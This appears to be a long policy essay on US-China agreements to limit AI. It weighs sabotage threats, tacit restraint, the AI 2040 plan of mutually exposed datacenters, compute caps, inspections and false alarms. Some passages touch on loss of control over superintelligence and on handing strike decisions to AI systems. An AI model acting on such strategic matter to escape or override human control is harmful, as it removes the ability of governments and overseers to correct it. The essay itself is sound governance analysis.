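| Sabotage and counter-attacks | 36 | 26 | 30 | 60 | 55 / 45 |
| Threats and mutual restraint | 60 | 34 | 38 | 36 | No agreement |

China can do equal damage in both illustrations, but the governments expect different outcomes if they fail to agree. When they expect attacks, they have a strong reason to settle, and the weaker side gets better terms. When they expect tolerable calm, inspection no longer seems worth the trouble. Threats are therefore most likely to displace an agreement when they seem to work well. Reducing the burden of inspection from four points to two for each country could revive the talks. The countries would then need 98 units between them, and a Chinese cap of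 36 to 38 would satisfy both.

The governments could also overestimate how long the quiet would last. Suppose that allowing realistically for accidents and false alarms would lower the fallbacks to 50 and 24. Any Chinese cap from 28 to 46 would then leave both countries better off, but governments that trusted the threats too much would not look for one.

Fear of attack can also make the leader more willing to accept equality. Fearon notes that a rising state may limit or give away some sources of its new strength to avoid a preventive war. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An American government that took Chinese threats seriously might offer to cap its own chips for the same reason. This possibility counts against the claim that neither side would make concessions for equality.

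The United States would still have to worry about what China did next. Chips resemble strategic territory because a state that gains them can bargain harder afterwards. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. This led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. If the United States reduced its chips until the caps stood at 55 and 45, it might similarly fear that China would demand still better terms.

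In Powell's analysis, bargaining over a source of power can fail if a single concession shifts power sharply, but it need not fail if each concession shifts power only slightly. This suggests that moving towards parity in small steps would be safer than making one large transfer, and Scher and colleagues already plan to build up their draft agreement in stages. Small steps might not be enough if AI research sped up suddenly above some amount of compute, because the step that crossed that threshold would shift the balance of power a great deal.

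### Whether restraint without a treaty is welcome

Some people might welcome threats in place of a treaty, because the United States and China may never sign an agreement to limit AI, and restraint without one could be the best available result. Cold War strategists took this possibility seriously. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement. Each held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Schelling counted this as arms control and argued that such arrangements rest on common interest and do not require trust.

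Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the idea in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that they allowed for unilateral, tacit and negotiated measures, and held that arms control and military strategy should have much the same aims: to avoid a war nobody wanted, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms race, and to limit the violence if war came. By that standard, sabotage threats that kept both countries from building superintelligence would be a success even without a signed agreement. But Schelling and Halperin also rejected the idea that military policy and arms control are alternatives, so their work gives little support to replacing talks with threats.

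Martin and Kelly (2026) also give this view some support in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, where they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If so, the two governments might manage it without a treaty, though each would still need some way to know that the other was holding back.

The opposite worry is that threats would reassure governments enough to stop them negotiating, and leave the world with an arrangement that eventually fails. Barnett and Scher judge the Threat of Sabotage scenario unacceptably dangerous because of war and loss of control over AI, but they do not make this argument. They rate the scenario's risk of war as high, its risks of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order as medium, and its risk of misuse as low. They rate an internationally coordinated halt as low risk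 on everything except political lock-in, which they rate as medium. They also ask how states might move from threats to a cooperative system, which suggests they do not think threats rule one out.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to encourage negotiation. Judging by the illustrations above, this is most likely while governments are frightened. If a few years passed without an attack, officials in both capitals could decide that the danger had passed and inspections were no longer worth the expense. The worry about lost motivation is therefore plausible, but it rests on bargaining theory, and nobody has observed such a loss in AI diplomacy.

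### What tacit restraint lacks

States that never negotiate have to find shared limits by watching each other. Schelling argued that such tacit limits must be simple and obvious, and must often forbid something entirely. Two enemies could both recognise a rule against using any nuclear weapons, but would be unlikely to settle independently on the same rule about permitted sizes or targets. For the same reason, Washington and Beijing could not arrive at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, or at caps of 55 and 45, without negotiating.

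One obvious limit for AI, a ban on fully automated AI research, is simple, but outsiders would struggle to see whether a laboratory was obeying it. Another, equal stocks of chips, would be easier to observe, but to reach it tacitly, the United States would have to dismantle most of its chips in the hope that China would stop adding to its own. Schelling also observed that the tacit understandings of the time mostly concerned what the superpowers did with their weapons, and seldom how many they owned. He thought that how a limit divided the gains would depend partly on the problem itself, and not only on the parties' preferences and bargaining skill. A weaker state that wants parity therefore cannot count on a tacit limit to provide it.

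Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Laws also use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. But a rival could miss a breakthrough inside a datacenter, whereas everyone would notice if a country's power grid failed. And vague laws work largely because courts decide what the words mean in each case, while two governments threatening each other have no court to do this.

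Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if other communication fails, a state can use an early, limited escalation to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. They also say that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. It is hard to see how one attack could do both. A company whose training run fails for no clear reason may not know it was attacked, let alone which rule it is supposed to have broken.

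*Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of 19th- and 20th-century arms races that did not end in war, lists deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and negotiation. A treaty would not remove these uncertainties, but it could give governments a forum for discussing them. If an American company started a dangerous training run without permission, Chinese officials could complain through that forum and ask Washington to stop it. Under tacit restraint, they might assume that Washington had ordered the run and decide how to attack it.

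A tacit limit is also easy to abandon. Schelling called the informal limits on warfare "uncertain and insecure" because nobody had even nominally promised to respect them. The moratorium on nuclear tests gave neither side any right of inspection, so neither could rule out that the other was conducting tests that were easy to hide. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing in 1961.

Finally, tacit restraint offers no way to decide when it is safe to continue. Barnett and Scher want a halt to last until researchers have good reason to believe that they can develop more powerful AI without catastrophe. Reaching that point requires shared research and someone with the authority to judge the results. Under mutual threats, a government that raised its own limit because it believed it had solved the safety problem would appear to its rival to be starting a dash. Barnett and Scher also warn that even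 if the two countries stopped fearing domination by each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

Existing models would be another problem. If some could already automate AI research, breakout times might be very short even with little compute. Barnett and Scher think states might then have to delete those models and go back to weaker ones. They expect this to be difficult to verify, and sabotage threats would not help prove that no copies remained. They hope that the openness needed to make threats stable could later become the basis for a verification system. Governments would have to start building that system while the threats still seemed to be preventing conflict.

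## Writing mutual vulnerability into the agreement: the AI 2040 proposal

A government that relies on sabotage may lose the ability to carry it out when its rival buries a datacenter or repairs a weakness. An agreement could prevent this by requiring each power to keep its AI facilities where the other can destroy them. The weaker state could then stop a breakout without having better spies or cyber forces than its rival.

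The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) develops this idea in detail. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will take it. Nor does it expect the agreement to be secure. Dave Friedman's critical essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) cites the group's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken within ten years. Much of the plan therefore concerns what would happen to the chips if it did.

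### How the agreement would work

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the two governments would proceed:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, by telling the few firms that make them to sell to licensed customers only and sending inspectors to check.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in datacenters too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The plan's authors estimate that this would locate 98.5 percent.
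3. They move those chips to licensed datacenters, where each side's inspectors can audit what the other is doing.
4. They let companies build more capable AI under a common ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, they stop raising it and use these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years. Friedman is more doubtful, because the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

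Companies would also publish nearly everything about how they train AI, although conversations with customers would stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that a company audited monthly would have a month to misbehave between visits and might convince a few officials that dangerous training was harmless safety research. Continuously updated public logs would let rival companies and foreign governments check for themselves.

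None of these steps stops the number of chips from growing. Plan A slows the growth in the mid-2030s with tradable limits on compute, but Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that the world's compute would still grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Kokotajlo wants the extra chips partly because they make safer designs practical. For example, an AI that reasons in readable text might need ten times the compute of one whose reasoning people cannot follow.

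If the agreement fails, companies could use the extra chips to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that superintelligence soon follows. Davidson compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an explosion about five times as fast, so 100 times the compute would make it about 25 times as fast, and 10,000 times about 625 times as fast. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. It assumes, for illustration, that other countries need three days to detect and stop it.

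| Year | Compute (2030 = 1) | Length of the explosion | Breakout margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 365 days | 362 days |
| 2033 | 100 | about 15 days | about 12 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 14 hours | more than two days too late |

Breakout time also shrinks in Gan's model, but far more slowly. Even if Davidson's figures are far too high, governments could still have very little time.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

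Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is meant to destroy the extra chips if the agreement breaks down. Under MACD, the two governments would create weaknesses on purpose, whereas MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, relies mainly on weaknesses that AI projects already have.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to create this mutual vulnerability and recommends using both. New American chips could be designed to stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The two countries could also build their new datacenters near each other's territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each could seize the other's datacenters, and Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips rather than let them be captured. Somebody might find a way around the codes, but a datacenter's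 location is much harder to get around. Remote sites should also make a general war less likely, because China would not have to fire missiles at datacenters in Northern Virginia.

Canadians and Mongolians might object to hosting the datacenters. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer in exchange for money, a share of the datacenters or some influence over AI. But a host could also destroy the datacenters on its territory, so the United States and China would each be giving a third country power over their chips. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations about who should have that power and thinks they could fail.

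According to Davidson, each country would put as much compute as it had before the deal into "cold storage," where its rival could not destroy it. Chip factories and AI-run robots would have to be as vulnerable as the new datacenters, because a country that still had them after an attack could soon replace what it had lost. Plan A confines them to special economic zones that the other side could easily destroy.

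### What would be equal

The two countries would have the same capability ceiling and could read the same research, so neither should have much better models than the other for long. They would also have the same power to destroy. Their stocks of chips would remain unequal, but the gap would narrow. In the figures Davidson takes from the plan, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal, China has 8 percent and everyone else has 12 percent. By 2040, the United States has 35 percent, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. The American lead over China therefore falls from 10 to 1 before the deal to 1.75 to 1 in 2040. The lead before the deal is larger than today's.

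That would bring breakout times fairly close together. If ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, then 1.75 times the compute makes it about 1.5 times as fast. A breakout that took China 15 days would take the United States about ten. Plan A therefore comes close to the kind of parity that is hardest to write into a treaty, without equal chip caps. But it lets China catch up in both chips and algorithms, which is a large concession for an American president.

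### A breakdown in 2040

Suppose that in 2040 an American company, with its government's support, directs AI systems to improve themselves in datacenters in Mongolia. Chinese companies and officials notice the new activity in the published logs within hours. China demands that the company stop, and the US government refuses. China then stops sending codes to the American chips and seizes the datacenters. The United States does the same to the Chinese datacenters in Canada.

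If the whole world had 100 units of compute before the deal, the plan's figures imply roughly these stocks:

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| 2040, agreement in force | 350,000 | 200,000 | 1.75 to 1 |
| After both sides' chips are gone | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| The same, if China had hidden every chip that inspectors missed | 80 | 9.5 | 8.4 to 1 |

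Both countries would be back where they started in chips, and an intelligence explosion would again take months. But they would know more than before, because companies would have published ten years of research, including methods the governments had banned them from using. Davidson also warns that the cheating country could copy its newest model out of the datacenters just before losing them, and so begin the next race ahead.

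The rest of the world would have 450,000 units in 2040. If those datacenters survived, almost all the remaining compute would belong to countries that had taken no part in the dispute. MACD would therefore have to cover them too, and it would no longer be symmetric. Davidson considers a case in which Europe has caught up with the leaders and placed some datacenters within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not then stop a European breakout without China's help, or stop Europe and China if they broke out together.

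A secret project would be a different kind of violation because there would be no logs to read. The AI 2040 team imagined one in detail, in which the Chinese government runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team estimates that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team gives it about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts by 2040 without being discovered. The main protection is that the public projects would stay ahead of it. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big datacenters to do it in a few months, and should therefore fear having no agreement even more.

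MACD works poorly against a secret project, because destroying the declared datacenters would leave the hidden one running and remove the public projects that were keeping ahead of it. In the table's units, a hidden stock of 1.5 is negligible beside the 550,000 that the United States and China hold in 2040. Once those are destroyed, the hidden chips would add almost a fifth to China's remaining stock.

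### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Davidson's greatest worry is that nobody would use the power to destroy the other side's compute. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation stops a country from firing first. Under MACD, the same fear would protect a country that cheated. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American datacenters meant losing its own. The factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and by 2040 they would make up most of the physical economy. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and citizens receive a dividend tied to compute, so an American president who set off MACD would cut off most voters' income.

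Deciding whether to punish a breakout would be hardest for China. It has 36 percent of the two powers' combined compute while the agreement lasts, and would have 9 percent after mutual destruction. If China punished an American breakout, it would lose its hard-won position and return to the gap that led it to want a deal. If the United States punished a Chinese breakout, it would regain its ten-to-one lead. The stronger state's threat would therefore be more credible even if both had equal power to destroy, although the weaker state would need a credible threat more.

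Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be enormous and says they should be. If destruction caused only small losses, governments would threaten it over tariffs. The losses should be just small enough that a major power would accept them to avoid losing control of its future. Governments would respond to less frightening threats with ordinary diplomatic pressure.

The interview also covers a case in which the threat fails. A new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are uneasy but not frightened enough to ruin their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo accepts this outcome as better than the present course because the world would have gained several years to study the problem. He thinks other countries would still act if they expected the United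 States to conquer them. But all of this depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and by 2040 they might have less than a day to do so. Kokotajlo names poor judgement by regulators as his team's greatest concern.

A commenter at Forethought replies that good enough verification would solve most of the problems Davidson raises. Verification would speed up detection, but it would not make a government more willing to wreck its own economy. Davidson suggests taking the decision away from people as the stock of chips grows, by programming reliable AI systems to bomb datacenters when they detect a violation. That would make the threat credible, but no one could step in if the systems made a mistake.

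### Unequal dependence on AI

If two countries can destroy each other's datacenters, the one that relies on datacenters more is more vulnerable. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn makes this point in an exchange with Kokotajlo beneath *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might sign the agreement, set off the destruction and come out ahead. American officials would anticipate this and refuse to sign.

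Suppose each economy produces 100 units a year, and exposed AI facilities account for 70 of them in the United States and 40 in China. If each country destroyed the other's exposed facilities, the American economy would produce 30 units and the Chinese economy 60. China would go from equality to a two-to-one lead, even though both countries had done what the treaty allowed.

These figures are invented, and nobody can know how much either economy will depend on AI in the 2030s. China might be less exposed, because it would have fewer chips under the plan and, as 1a3orn notes, already leads in electricity, industrial robots and machine tools. But the American advantage in cold storage points the other way. The United States would recover faster if recovery depended on AI research, and China would if it depended on ordinary industry.

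Governments can also change how much they depend on AI. If a state kept power stations, hospitals and armed forces that worked without AI, its threat to destroy everyone's datacenters would become more believable. Its rival would have to make similar preparations or accept a weaker position. Throughout, inspectors counting chips could still find both sides in full compliance.

### Pre-emption and false alarms

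Friedman objects that deliberate exposure would make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear powers have forces that can survive a first strike, so their leaders can wait before responding to an alarm. Exposed datacenters would be valuable hostages, and Friedman expects them to encourage pre-emption, seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction in a false alarm.

This part of the comparison doesn't quite fit, because a country might strike an enemy's missiles first to keep the enemy from firing them, but a government would not retaliate with datacenters. If the United States cut off the Chinese chips, China could still withhold its own codes and seize the datacenters in Mongolia. Striking first would therefore bring little advantage unless the victim's armed forces relied on AI running in those datacenters, which they well might by 2040.

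Countries would have a stronger reason to act early if a rival tried to escape the threat. Davidson imagines a country that secretly disables the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepares to defend its datacenters with troops. A rival that discovered these preparations would have to act before they were complete or lose the ability to act. Davidson would therefore forbid countries to keep any military presence in or near the place where their datacenters are located, so that troops there would give inspectors an early, visible sign that something was wrong.

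Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows the other has radar. The research itself gives no comparable sign. 1a3orn compares MACD to a nuclear stand-off in which a panel of quarrelsome experts has to decide whether anyone has launched. A government could destroy datacenters over harmless research, or use a doubtful finding as an excuse to destroy them for some other reason.

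### Settling disputes

The scenario includes a dispute of this kind in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve of the work, but American regulators think it could defeat existing safety tests. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

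1a3orn objects that the AI 2040 proposal includes no procedure for settling disputes. International agreements usually exist to replace threats with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes, and governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how disagreements would be settled. 1a3orn doubts that the omission was an oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

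Kokotajlo replies that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argues that even the loose version improves on the status quo, because governments would at least know what research was under way and have some means of stopping it. 1a3orn answers that an official deciding whether to sign would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite danger from a rival. Kokotajlo's comparison with the status quo is a good reason to want the plan, but it does not explain why either government would accept it.

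A procedure might achieve little in an emergency. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows five days for answering a complaint. That would be workable in 2033, when an explosion would last about 15 days, but by 2040 an explosion could be over within the 36 hours the accused state has just to acknowledge the complaint. A procedure could still help with slower disputes like the one in 2031, where the two sides have months to commission tests and agree on a temporary halt.

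### A cap on chips instead

MACD takes the place of a cap on each country's total stock of chips. A ceiling on capability cannot keep breakout slow while compute grows 10,000-fold, so governments must either prevent that growth or be able to reverse it. Davidson would first prevent it by having countries stop making new chips and building new factories, while AI improved slowly through better algorithms. If this agreement failed, companies would still need years to build the extra datacenters.

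Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it, but he explains why the team chose otherwise. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm the way troops can destroy a datacenter. New ways of training AI are also more likely than larger versions of familiar models to break existing safety methods. Davidson concedes that algorithms would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would, and is unsure which approach is safer overall. The case for starting with a ban on new chips is that governments could later change their minds and build more datacenters, but would find it very hard to give up ones their economies already relied on.

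A ban would also preserve the American lead. If both countries stopped at the plan's pre-deal figures, China would have a tenth of America's compute, and its negotiators would again have to either demand equal caps or trust some other protection. Davidson sees an advantage in keeping the present balance, because he fears Plan A would leave China well placed to win a race if the agreement collapsed.

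Even under MACD, the question of equal caps arises again for the reserves in cold storage. These reserves determine how strong each country would be after a breakdown, and so how willing it would be to carry out its threat. If they followed the 2040 split, with 35 units for the United States and 20 for China, mutual destruction would leave the ratio at 1.75 to one, and China would no longer lose its standing by punishing an American breakout. That split would require the United States to give up more than half of its reserve and allow China to more than double its own.

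## The case that an agreement must hold without sabotage threats

The proposals described so far all depend on a government being willing to wreck a rival's datacenters because of what it believes is happening inside them. Critics doubt that governments would know enough to make that decision well. If they are right, a weaker state cannot count on sabotage to make up for a shortage of chips, and rivals cannot count on it in place of a treaty. The agreed limits and inspections would then have to give each side time to respond to cheating without attacking. Most of these critics were responding to MAIM and did not discuss compute caps, so their objections support an agreement that holds without sabotage threats, but they do not describe what it would look like.

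### What a rival can see

Governments would watch a rival's compute, chips and datacenters most closely, because these are hard to hide. Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on observability, considers them poor guides to a rival's progress, because progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from the same data. Satellite photographs show none of these. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having needed much less hardware than American developers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

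Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design that needed no extra chips, and do nothing while China reached superintelligence. Closer spying would help, but a spy who can tell how far a project has advanced can often steal its methods too. The rival would therefore have reason to suspect every monitor of theft, and to spread false reports that its work was going badly.

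Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, months or years pass between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would be long enough for rivals to notice and act. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's essay also expects that rivals could detect thousands of AI systems doing research. A datacenter working on that scale would certainly be visible, but from outside it might look much the same as one answering customers' questions. If the last stage took only days, spies would have little time to find out which it was.

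A compute cap avoids part of this problem because inspectors measure computing power rather than AI progress. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that better algorithms can make a cap out of date too. Both approaches therefore rely on an imperfect measure, but a mistake does less harm under a cap. Parties who learn that a cap is out of date can lower it at their next meeting, whereas a government that has misread its rival's progress may already have destroyed a harmless datacenter.

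### Where the red line would be

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that gradual progress in AI would ever offer an obvious moment to attack, a doubt *Refining MAIM* also raises. They add that because training a model is ordinary business today, a government that fired missiles at a datacenter to enforce the line would look like the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this perception to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

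Hendrycks and Khoja give American hints of nuclear retaliation for a severe cyberattack as an example of a vague line that deters. The same example can also count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney find the hint in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review and worry that China's leaders could decide sabotage was too dangerous, because a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might cross that line. Both readings are plausible. Together they suggest that vagueness mostly restrains whoever has to take the dramatic step. Under MAIM that is the saboteur, since the racing state only has to continue its research.

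Precise red lines also have drawbacks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND notes that a rival can safely go right up to a line it can see. Leaders also dislike committing in advance, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out specific threats over the past decade. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can also be too vague, because a rival would learn very little from a threat to act against "AGI". They would start with a loose line and clarify it through talks.

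A treaty makes it easier to draw the line early, as *Refining MAIM* recommends. A state that goes right up to an early line is still a long way from superintelligence. But a unilateral threat to enforce an early line is hard to believe, because few governments would risk war over a modest training run that does no harm in itself. Once both governments have signed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a larger run is evidence of bad faith whatever model it produces, and the other side can respond with something milder than an attack.

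### False alarms

Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in 2025 that governments practising MAIM would study each other's laboratories obsessively and could easily misread what they saw. They wrote that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the warning and doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

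Even good analysts would not remove the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 large projects look suspicious over the life of an agreement, and one of them is a real dash for superintelligence. Analysts recognise a real dash 90 percent of the time and mistake a harmless project for one 10 percent of the time. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

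A government might attack anyway. If it was sure the attack would work and thought domination by a rival would be five times as bad as the war the attack would start, it would attack whenever the chance of a real dash exceeded one in five. Each alarm in the example has about a one-in-three chance of being correct, so this government would attack. High stakes make a sabotage threat more believable, but they also lead a government to carry it out on weaker evidence.

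Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race, which would leave both governments frightened and badly informed even if no one had proposed MAIM. They expect MAIM's safeguards to reduce the danger. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and he thinks leaders tend to avoid risks they recognise as large. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can escalate.

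This is a good argument for organised threats when the alternative is an unrestrained race, but a weaker one for adding them to an agreement, which would already have slowed the race and sent in inspectors. As Coe and Vaynman note, false alarms make any arms deal harder to sustain, because a state may comply and still be punished. A state could tolerate several false alarms if each led to a few weeks of extra inspections, but it could hardly tolerate one that led to the sabotage of its largest datacenters. Some danger would remain under any treaty, since governments could still carry out sabotage even if the text left it out.

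### How inspections could help an attacker

Sabotage threats may make inspections too dangerous to accept, though supporters of the threats expect them to encourage inspections. Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. A deal between them requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough that the first state prefers to comply, but doesn't reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The model can cover sabotage because the second state's possible responses include limited strikes.

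Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of cheating succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt in that period. S is the extra value that the deal creates for the two states together. The watching state can offer all of S as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off a state is after cheating successfully than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. A state that cheats loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons end the deal, or if it fails and the monitors notice.

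Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a sabotage threat makes punishment 5 units worse for the cheat, S rises to 15 and G to 55. The table gives the lowest chance of detection that would keep the first state honest.

| Chance that cheating succeeds in one period | Detection needed without a sabotage threat | Detection needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 7% |
| 10% | 33% | 22% |
| 15% | 59% | 39% |

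The threat allows a deal to work with less inspection, but it also reduces how much inspection a state can safely accept. Suppose the inspected state could tolerate a 45 percent chance of detection if inspectors' findings could lead only to sanctions, but only 20 percent if they could guide an attack. A deal is possible in the first two rows without the threat, and only in the first row with it. If the tolerable level had fallen to 30 percent instead, the threat would have done no harm. The effect of threats on an AI agreement depends on whether they reduce the required level of inspection more than the tolerable level, and nobody has estimated either for datacenters.

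Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a state that found inspections too dangerous. International inspectors were looking for banned weapons while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting his life. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. American officials took this as evidence that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

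Datacenter inspections could create a similar problem. Daley explains that monitors checking whether a training run stayed under a limit might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A government planning sabotage would want much the same information. Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself, because a nervous state will restrict its data, which will leave more doubt about its compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

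How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, think this difficulty rules out arms control for AI altogether. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Inspectors checking an advanced AI model would probably need to see its algorithms and training data, which both companies and armed forces depend on. This objection applies to any agreement on AI models, with or without sabotage threats. It applies less to a compute cap, because inspectors would need to know how much computation a datacenter has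 done but not necessarily how its models work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check compliance while protecting these secrets. Chips could keep logs for confidential analysis, devices on network cables could compare traffic with what the operator declared, and power meters could show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage would provide separate evidence. Much of the hardware does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade it until researchers make substantial progress.

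The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles is an encouraging precedent. Negotiators had got stuck on "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which neither side could really accept. They settled for less access and a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

### Hardening, and promises not to harden

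A government that expects sabotage has good reason to protect its AI projects. Mueller lists air and cyber defences, stronger buildings and software, spare capacity, concealment and deception as ways to do this. Mazarr recommends that the United States defend its AI infrastructure and hide and disperse parts of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

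Concealment and dispersal make violations take longer to detect, which shrinks the breakout margin. Other protective measures, such as burying or guarding datacenters, do less damage to an agreement. Inspectors can count chips in a bunker as well as in a warehouse if they know where the bunker is and can get in. An agreement that did not rely on sabotage could therefore forbid only secret datacenters and let states bury and guard their declared ones, while an agreement that did rely on it would also have to restrict burying and guarding.

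Supporters of MAIM would restrict both hiding and hardening compute. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects left open to disruption, and a reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states could agree to concentrate their compute, disclose its amount and location, and not harden it. If states kept these promises, a weaker state could keep relying on sabotage, and its rival would have less reason to hide anything.

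Mueller doubts that deliberate vulnerability would be easy to arrange, because American AI infrastructure is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. The vulnerability would reassure China only if Chinese leaders believed they could do enough damage to matter.

A promise not to harden datacenters would be even more difficult to verify. Satellites can show whether a datacenter is underground or has air defences nearby. But to establish that its software was still vulnerable, inspectors would have to study the defences themselves, and they would learn exactly what an attacker wanted to know. Sensors that report only whether a site complies would not help, because a report of compliance would reveal the secret itself, that the site could be sabotaged.

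The leading state may not want to make the promise. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, keeps rivals uncertain about them and commits in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it preserves the chance of a decisive American victory. Promising to stay vulnerable would mean giving up that chance, so the United States might resist it as strongly as a demand for equal caps.

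### What would replace the threats

The critics disagree about what to do instead, and several do not propose limits on compute. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes while they protect themselves and keep up with each other's progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could take control. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Arnold hopes to repair MAIM with better indicators and clearer thresholds. Anyone who accepts their objections but still thinks limits are necessary has to make them work without sabotage, by setting lower caps, lengthening everyone's margins or making the margins equal.

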